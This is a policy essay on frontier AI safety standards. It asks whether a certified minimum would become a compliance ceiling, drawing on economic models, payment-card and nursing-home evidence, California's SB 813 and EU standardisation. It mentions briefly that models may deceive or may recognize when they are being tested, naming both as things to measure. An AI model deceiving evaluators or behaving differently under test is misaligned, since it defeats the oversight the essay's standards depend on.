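Whether the public is safer depends on which developer has the most dangerous model. A rough measure of expected harm multiplies the danger of each developer's model by the number of points its score falls short of 10, then adds the three results. In the table, the most dangerous model has a danger of 8 and the other two each have a danger of 1.

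| Who has the most dangerous model | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all three have a danger of 1) | 16 | 15 |
| The developer that scored 2 | 72 | 50 |
| The developer that scored 8 | 30 | 50 |

With these numbers, the minimum does more harm than good if the best developer's model is over a third more dangerous than each of the others. If the best developer had stayed at 8, the minimum would have reduced harm in every case.

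The calculation assumes that each point on the scale is worth the same, which may be wrong. If a state could steal the weights from any developer that scores below 7, raising one developer from 2 to 5 would not stop that state, but lowering another from 8 to 5 would expose the only protected model.

Frontier AI doesn't match any one row. Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the most capable models and had the highest overall scores in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues also count Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta among the five most capable developers, and all three scored below the median on governance. A certified minimum could therefore raise standards at some of the most dangerous developers and lower them at others, although these scores measure written promises rather than practice.

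### Four reasons to stop at the minimum

The simplest reason a certified minimum can displace better practice is money. When a safety team wants $3 million for tests the standard doesn't mention, someone in finance has to approve it. Before the standard existed, that person had to judge whether the tests were worth the cost. Now it is easier to ask which clause requires them, and the team may lose the funding if it can't name one.

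Customers may also stop rewarding the better developer. If a certificate shows only that a company passed, a hospital or bank cannot use it to tell a developer that scores 5 from one that scores 8. *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) studies an extreme case, in which shoppers can't identify who grew a vegetable. Producers then share one reputation, so good quality benefits rivals as well as the firm that paid for it. A minimum standard helps in such a market. AI customers know who made a model, so a careful developer can build its own reputation, but a pass-only certificate could make that harder.

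A certified minimum can displace better practice more strongly when the certificate shields a company from lawsuits, because extra precautions then no longer reduce what the company might have to pay. The company may even prefer not to look for further dangers, since it could lose that protection if there were evidence that it knew about one.

The last reason applies even to a company that intends to exceed the minimum. Suppose a safety team of 20 has to spend a quarter of its time collecting documents for auditors. Unless the company hires more people, that leaves the equivalent of 15 to read strange transcripts and follow up on unexpected test results. Auditors can easily spot a missing document but probably won't notice that the team had no time to start an investigation.

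### What economic models predict

In 1979, Hayne Leland analysed minimum quality standards in markets where buyers cannot see quality before they pay. Buyers in these markets offer a price based on average quality, so the best sellers leave and the average falls. A minimum standard can keep the best sellers in the market by excluding the worst. But sellers in Leland's model choose only whether to sell, not how good their product is, so the model cannot produce a compliance ceiling, where sellers do no more than the minimum requires.

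In later models, firms choose their quality. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, considers firms that pay a fixed cost for better quality and then compete on price. They prefer to offer different qualities, because similar products lead to a price war. A minimum forces the worse firm to improve, which narrows the quality gap. The better firm then raises its own quality to restore part of the gap, although it already met the standard. In this model, every consumer gains. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, also find that both firms improve.

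Other assumptions give less encouraging results. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, Garella (2003) lets the two products differ in style as well as quality. The higher-quality firm then responds to a binding minimum by lowering its quality, and average quality in the market may fall. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) keeps the fixed cost of quality but has firms compete on quantity instead of price. A mild minimum then reduces the combined benefit to firms and consumers.

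It is hard to say which of these models fits frontier AI best. Developers compete partly on price, and much of the cost of safety research is fixed, as in Ronnen's model. But in that model, the higher-quality firm improves its product because customers pay for the improvement. A customer who pays for a model that writes good code gains little from the developer's work to stop a stranger from making a virus, so a developer trying to stand out might spend on capability instead. Ronnen's result therefore supports a minimum more strongly for safety features that buyers can see and value, such as protection of their own data, than for safeguards that mostly protect other people.

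### Evidence from card payments and nursing homes

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is a natural place to check whether a certified minimum displaces better practice, because shops and banks have worked under it since 2004. The US retailer Target was certified as compliant in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. Within three months, attackers had stolen the details of about 40 million payment cards. A certified company can therefore still suffer a huge breach, but this case doesn't show that certification made Target less careful, since it might have been just as vulnerable, or more so, without the standard.

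Figures for many companies are also hard to interpret because companies don't always maintain the certified minimum. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that 27.9% of organizations were fully compliant in 2019 when assessors checked them between annual validations, down from 55.4% in 2016. Many companies apparently meet the standard for the audit and then fall out of compliance.

Noncompliance at breached companies is weak evidence that the standard works. Its defenders point out that investigators usually find a breached company was not fully compliant at the time, but if only 28% of companies comply on an ordinary day, about 72% of breached companies would be out of compliance even if the standard made no difference. Investigators also look much harder for lapses after a breach than auditors do in a normal year.

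Research on nursing homes gives a clearer effect size. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) examined rules in California and Ohio that required a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. Total hours rose by 5% on average, and inspectors found fewer severe deficiencies. But the rules counted a nurse's aide's hours the same as a registered nurse's and excluded staff such as cleaners. Homes shifted towards less qualified carers and cut the excluded staff.

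This resembles the shift from judgement to paperwork in an AI company. The minimum seems to have done some good overall, although homes economized on whatever it left out. We can't tell from the 5% average whether the homes with the most staff cut back, which would be the better test of a compliance ceiling. Such a test in AI would need safety scores for the same developers before and after a standard, with separate results for those that started above it. No certified minimum for dangerous AI capabilities has existed long enough to produce these scores, so the case for a compliance ceiling in frontier AI rests mostly on arguments about incentives.

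### What California gave audited developers

California came close to testing the effect of legal protection. An early version of Senate Bill 813, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have let private organizations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

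The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The staff described this approach as "setting a ceiling", because developers would only have to do enough to keep their certificates. They also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their requirements.

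Supporters replied that independent experts could update safety rules faster than a government agency, and that the arrangement would encourage developers to adopt the latest precautions. That is a good argument for independent certification, but not necessarily for legal immunity, because, as the staff noted, a certificate could attract developers simply because customers and government buyers trust it.

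The protection shrank as the bill changed, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amended in spring 2025 | Courts presume that a certified model's developer took due care, but the injured person can present evidence against this |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

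The enacted law no longer provides for certifying models. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will instead designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire one, and the state does not endorse the models that auditors examine. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a company liable.

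A developer that pays for an audit therefore gains evidence but not immunity. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's commentary, says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also help the developer's opponents in court, since an audit report that warned of a danger would be relevant too. It may not change much, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards, as a lawyers' association told the Senate committee.

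Two features could still encourage developers to stop at the minimum. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to its findings, so a developer might try to impress a jury with a mediocre audit. The law also defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which would have given developers a way to show that they did more than the law required. The enacted definition omits that category.

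OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion bill that creates a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the bills, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for auditors by 1 May 2027. He also asked for recommendations on stronger measures, such as placing auditors inside frontier companies, so California does not seem to regard the new laws as final.

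A federal law could set a firmer limit on what states require. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework that would build on state laws and then override state rules on the same frontier risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that state law could disappear before the tests and auditors needed for the federal system exist. Even after the federal system was finished, states could not require more on those risks, although companies could still do more voluntarily.

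OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from liability, and calls the state requirements a foundation. But Khan points out that the proposal doesn't settle whether following the federal rules would protect a company in court or only count as evidence of care. The first and last versions of California's SB 813 differed on this same question.

### Have developers' promises moved towards the law?

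Several leading developers have weakened their published commitments, which is what outsiders would see if developers treated a minimum standard as a ceiling. xAI's February 2025 framework promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, the August version dropped that promise and said only that xAI may show certain outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to roughly doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the company removed that figure. It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks to justify releasing a model.

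Legal minimums can't be blamed for all of these changes. xAI made its changes before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic says it dropped its pledge to pause because of its competitors. Stelling and colleagues don't attribute any of the changes to a law, and they caution that a company may weaken its published text while keeping or improving what it does internally.

SB 53 also sets few specific requirements for developers' promises to converge on, since developers still choose most of the content of their frameworks. But because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a careful company might keep its better practices and stop writing them down. Outsiders would then find it harder to notice if the company later dropped them.

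In autumn 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what SB 53 requires by agreeing to let outside researchers work inside their companies. They did so after a series of serious incidents and under heavy public pressure, so it is too early to know whether they would continue once a cheaper form of assessment was enough to meet a standard.

### Four remedies

If certificates hide differences between developers, the obvious remedy is for them to show more than whether a developer passed. Certificates based on RAND's security levels could do this by distinguishing a developer at SL3 from one at SL2. In the example with three developers, recognizing a second level at 8 would give the best developer a reason to stay at 8. If the others rose to 5, the average would be 6 instead of 5.

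Levels can still discourage developers from doing more than their level requires, though. If the thresholds are 5 and 8, a developer scoring 7 gets the same certificate as one scoring 5, so it may drop to 5 unless it can reach 8 cheaply. Public scores with finer steps would reduce this problem, but they need measurements that assessors agree on. That seems feasible for some security controls and for how quickly staff respond to alerts. A single score for a model's overall safety would look more precise than it is, so it would be better to publish the separate results and let customers compare them.

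To avoid giving certified developers too much legal protection, the law should withhold it when a developer knew of a danger and did not act. A court could accept a certificate as evidence of ordinary care, but not as a defense for ignoring an internal report that a model helps novices make a virus. This rule alone might tempt companies to avoid looking for dangers, so the law should also cover dangers that a reasonable developer would have discovered, for example by running a test that its competitors use routinely. Companies would be less certain of the outcome in court than they would be with immunity, but that uncertainty helps keep them looking for problems.

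Raising the minimum as the best practice improves could protect safety budgets. Japan's Top Runner programme has regulated the energy efficiency of appliances this way since the late 1990s, basing future targets on the most efficient products already on sale. Under a similar rule for AI, a safety team could argue that spending now will save the company from a rush later. A leading developer may also welcome the rule because its competitors will have to bear the same costs.

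However, the committee can keep raising the minimum only if some developers exceed it. If the best developer in the example drops from 8 to 5 as soon as the standard takes effect, the committee will find no better practice to copy and the minimum will stay at 5. The committee should therefore record what the leading developers do before it publishes the first edition. It also has to make sharing good practices worthwhile, or developers will hide their best safeguards to avoid a higher requirement. A public level above the minimum would help, because a developer has to reveal a practice to get credit for it.

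How much paperwork a standard creates depends partly on its design. SB 813 requires the state agency to accept existing audits, where practicable, if they meet substantially similar requirements. A standard could likewise let developers use one set of logs for several regulators and keep its compulsory part short. Auditors could also spend part of their time on a problem they choose, such as tracing how the company handled one unexpected test result. A developer couldn't prepare documents for that in advance, so it would have more reason to keep people who investigate such results properly.

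None of these remedies has a track record in frontier AI, so a standards body should check whether the leading developers' practices are getting worse. It could ask an independent assessor to take the same measurements each year, including some the standard does not require, such as how many staff investigate unexplained behaviour. If the leading developers' figures fell while every developer kept passing, the standards body would have a reason to add a higher level or raise the minimum. A government that had attached legal benefits to the certificate could withdraw them until the standards body acted.

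## How could frontier AI safety be standardized in part?

Several proposals would standardize the more settled parts of frontier AI safety now and cover the rest with looser guidance. They differ mainly in who would write the detailed rules and how a practice would move from guidance to requirement.

### High-level standards with separate specifications

Roberts and Ziosi conclude from their 50 interviews that formal bodies such as ISO should write high-level standards on well-established topics and leave out the newest problems. Faster organizations, such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed technical specifications. For example, an ISO standard could require developers to test each model and keep records, and a government institute could publish a list of suitable tests and revise it every few months.

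Most products don't need this extra layer. A standard for shipping containers, for example, can give all the dimensions and performance requirements a manufacturer needs. A standard for frontier AI can't do this, because the details of tests change too quickly and some properties of a model only become apparent in use.

Roberts and Ziosi also considered leaving standards to newer organizations, but they would keep the formal bodies, whose standards governments already use in regulation. For the internet, ISO's own standards had little success, and companies supported the Internet Engineering Task Force instead. Roberts and Ziosi think AI is different because AI companies, unlike internet companies, mostly don't need shared standards for their products to work together.

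This plan is weakest where a standard connects to its specifications. If the standard accepted any recognized specification, a company could choose the most lenient one. If it accepted only one, the organization that wrote that specification would in effect set the rule without a formal body's safeguards. MLCommons has a liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that ties with the government institutes, which work on tests of dangerous capabilities, appeared weak.

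Their case study was fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it represents every area. Some of its difficulties are specific to fairness. Under a common US rule, a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate, and one interviewee said that following a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Countries probably disagree much less about whether a model should help someone make a virus, though they may still disagree about how much risk to accept.

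Other difficulties would probably be worse for severe risks. A developer can look for bias in thousands of ordinary decisions, but it has almost no catastrophes to learn from, and much of the evidence about weapons has to stay secret. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it was a relatively mature area. If committees struggle to agree on how to measure bias in language models, they will probably struggle more to agree on how to measure deception. The fairness case is also a poor guide to securing model weights, where a committee can borrow controls from ordinary IT. The advice to split the work therefore applies better to frontier safety than the specific findings about fairness do.

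### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with principles and adding rules as practice matures. A principle might require a developer to keep risk at an acceptable level, while a rule would specify which test to run. The paper suggests deciding how specific a requirement should be based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. It applies these criteria to nine practices from a UK government list.

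| Suggested level of detail | Practices | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly specific | Reports on models; channels for reporting security flaws; labels on AI-generated material | Existing practices to copy |
| In between | Security, including model weights | Experts know a lot about security, but attacks specific to AI are uncertain |
| Abstract | Safety frameworks with capability thresholds; model tests and red-teaming; prevention of misuse; research on risks; checks on training data | Experts disagree, or the best methods are changing |

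The order still looks about right two years later, but the middle category combines ordinary controls, such as hardware login keys, with defences against attacks by states. A standard could be much more specific about the ordinary controls.

As long as most requirements remain abstract, Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch closely how each developer applies them, possibly with officials working permanently in its offices. They assume that regulators can judge a company's practices before they can write detailed rules. That is plausible, since an official may recognize a poor test without knowing how to design a good one. But if a regulator can't judge those practices either, the developer will decide what "acceptable risk" means.

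The proposal also doesn't specify what would trigger the move from principles to rules, and regulators don't always move in that direction. The US nuclear regulator began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and were considered too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators know less than the AI industry. A frontier AI standard should still have reviews that can loosen a requirement as well as tighten it.

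### Provisional documents and early drafts

ISO can publish a document without presenting its subject as settled. It has several types of document for different purposes:

| Document | Purpose | Possible use in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Report (TR) | To give information without setting requirements | A survey of ways to detect whether a model recognizes a test |
| Technical Specification (TS) | To set requirements on a subject that is still developing | Containment of agents during tests |
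| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | To meet an urgent need, sometimes with a text from an outside organization | A reporting format that evaluators already use |
| International Standard | To set requirements that have full consensus | Ordinary security controls for model weights |

ISO uses the label "Technical Specification" when agreement on a subject is incomplete, so a document with that label may be quite general, unlike the detailed specifications in Roberts and Ziosi's plan.

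A Technical Specification can follow a Technical Report on the same subject. ISO and IEC published a Technical Report on bias in 2021 and a Technical Specification on treating it in 2024. A Technical Report can also explain how to use other documents, as would the one proposed on BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

These labels help only if people notice them. A purchasing contract could cite a Technical Specification as if it were a full standard, and a company could advertise that it follows "ISO rules" without naming the type of document. A PAS can also be published more because the need is urgent than because the practice is mature. ISO converts a PAS into another type of document or withdraws it within six years. Six years is about twice as long as frontier developers have had published safety policies, so a frontier AI text would need a much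 earlier review.

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to shorten the early stages of standardization. NIST collects comments from a wide range of people, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a formal committee. People who can't attend years of meetings can influence the starting point. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that this was not enough, because only full participation would give them real influence. The committee can still rewrite the draft and must reach consensus.

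A zero draft can also show that a subject is less ready than it seemed. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, NIST's 2024 plan listed shared testing practices as urgent and ready to standardize, and interpretability as needing more basic science. Two years later, NIST's text on testing was still an outline.

### Who would decide that a practice is ready?

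Paskov and colleagues propose an EU task force that would make this decision for model tests. It would also encourage software that makes it easy for other organizations to run the same tests. They suggest two bodies created by the AI Act that could host the task force. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts is already tasked with helping to develop testing methods. The European standards body CEN has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum and could pass results on to ISO.

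The panel seems better suited to quick revisions, and the forum to turning settled methods into formal standards. In either body, a small group of researchers might favour the methods they use. Publishing objections alongside each decision would help outsiders notice this.

A more ambitious idea, which O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung suggest exploring in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a new standards body only for the safety of very advanced AI. They explain that in the US, industry experts often converge on a practice, a private body turns it into a standard, and a law later refers to the standard. They worry that existing bodies will overlook the most severe risks. Their ideal body would publish its standards for free, update them very quickly, and state how much each one reduces the worst risks.

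Such a body would take several years to build. Nobody can yet reliably measure how much most AI safety practices reduce the worst risks. A specialized body could also end up with a narrow membership. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that industry employees are heavily represented in standards bodies.

A reply to their essay suggests a recurring survey, which would take far fewer resources. Experts would rate how mature each practice is and how urgently it needs a standard. Repeating the survey would show whether agreement was growing, and a committee could start with the practices that scored well.

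The survey should ask about specific requirements, for example whether two competent assessors would reach the same verdict, because experts can agree on an activity without agreeing on a method. In a 2023 survey that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities. A year later, Schuett and colleagues still thought that best practices for such tests did not exist.

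The survey should also report answers by group. Suppose 90% of developers' staff consider a test ready but only 40% of outside evaluators do. If the groups were the same size, the average would be 65%, which would look like moderate support and hide the disagreement. Even unanimous answers would only be opinions; software engineers in the 1990s, for example, were confident about many untested methods. The survey could help a committee choose what to examine first, but it could not replace trials with assessors.

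### The EU's code and standards

The EU is trying two approaches under the AI Act. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some hiring software, companies are supposed to rely mainly on harmonised standards. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU started with a code of practice and left standards for later.

The standards for high-risk systems have taken a long time. The European Commission first requested them in May 2023. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC adopted one of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU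 AI Act* (2026). The standard covers a company's management process, the kind of subject Roberts and Ziosi think formal bodies handle best.

After a standard is adopted, the European Commission has to review it before its reference can appear in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only if its reference appears there.

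The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for others, a delay of 12 months.

For general-purpose models, by contrast, the Code of Practice was ready just before the duties began to apply in August 2025. It could appear sooner because it did not require formal consensus, but it leaves many choices to each signatory.

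Harmonised standards on severe risks from general-purpose models still seem a long way off. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes CEN-CENELEC's current work as serving the requirements for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026) notes that the Official Journal can cite a harmonised standard only if the Commission has requested it. The Commission does not seem to have requested any on severe risks from general-purpose models. EN 18286 took almost 38 months from the original request to adoption. If the Commission made a new request in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the first standard would be adopted in about March 2030.

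The Commission could use that time to see where companies' methods agree, since the Code's signatories already send the AI Office reports on their models. Each request lists the documents the Commission wants, with requirements and deadlines. The Commission could therefore ask for standard incident-report fields first and leave out test methods until there is more agreement on them.

### Expiry dates, fixed goals and separate modules

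A partial standard could also give some clauses an expiry date, set a goal and let developers choose the method, or consist of modules that different groups revise at different speeds.

An expiry date works best on a clause that makes compliance easier. Suppose a standard accepts a virology test as sufficient evidence until June 2028. If nobody renews that clause, developers still have to assess the danger, but they can no longer rely on that test alone. An expiry date on the duty to assess would be riskier, because a late review would leave developers with no duty.

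Standards that set fixed goals suit safeguards whose techniques change quickly. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks without prescribing how to achieve it. The European Commission describes harmonised standards for high-risk systems as "technology-neutral and performance-based". But assessors still have to measure the result, and their measurement of jailbreak resistance is only as good as the attacks they try.

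Modules let a committee combine these approaches. A standard for frontier developers might have three:

| Module | Contents | Maintainer | Review | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Terms, responsibilities, report fields | Formal standards body | Every 5 years | The text stays in force |
| Security | Controls for model weights | Security experts under that body | Every 2 years | Controls stay in force, with equivalent ones allowed |
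| Tests | Methods that count as evidence | Government institute | Every 3 months | Methods on the list no longer count as sufficient |

The institute could review the list of tests 20 times before the core was due for its first review. A dispute about a virology test would not delay a change to the login rules.

Modules also create work, because a certificate would have to name the edition of each one and companies would need time to adjust to changes. The modules could also contradict each other. If the core changed its definition of "model version", for instance, an old test result might apply to a different set of models. Someone would have to check every change against the other modules, which would slow updates to the fast-changing ones a little.

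### Could people mistake a partial standard for a full one?

Someone who reads that a developer follows an international AI safety standard may assume that the standard covers everything important. The SL5 draft already poses this risk, because its title names a security level that a company could not reach by meeting the draft's controls alone.

A certificate could reduce the confusion by listing all the main safety practices, including those the standard omits. If the standard covered only weight security, model reports and incident reporting, the certificate would list capability tests, thresholds, misuse safeguards, governance and alignment as "not assessed". O'Keefe and colleagues would also forbid developers from concluding that a system is safe just because it meets a list of requirements.

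Many people will see only a logo or a press release, so a certificate's legal effect matters more than its wording. A law should give credit only for the duties the standard covers and let regulators act on everything else. A standards body could also show draft certificates to a few hundred buyers and ask what they think the developer has proved. If many answered "that the model is safe", the body could redesign the certificate before issuing any.

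### Would effort drift to what is easy to certify?

Better labels would not help if companies moved people away from uncertified work. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, with 30 working on security and reports and 70 on tests and alignment. Customers start asking for a certificate that covers only security and reports, so the company moves 20 people from the second group to the first. Every certified measure might improve, while tests and alignment, the hardest problems, would lose more than a quarter of their staff. Some nursing homes did something similar when a minimum standard counted only certain workers.

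Standards work can also take up researchers' time. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that safety researchers should not lightly give up research for committee work. The reply to their essay suggests that companies should employ dedicated standards staff, who would consult researchers only when needed.

But a partial standard might also free up staff. If ten people write separate reports for customers and regulators, and a common format lets four people do that work, the other six could study alignment. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A general legal duty to manage the uncertified risks, with outside review, would at least give a company a reason not to neglect them.

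This objection seems more serious than the worry about misleading certificates, because it could also affect governments. Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour works only if someone keeps funding the fast-moving part. If a government supported a certification scheme but cut its AI institute's testing budget, companies would keep meeting the settled requirements while the list of tests went out of date.
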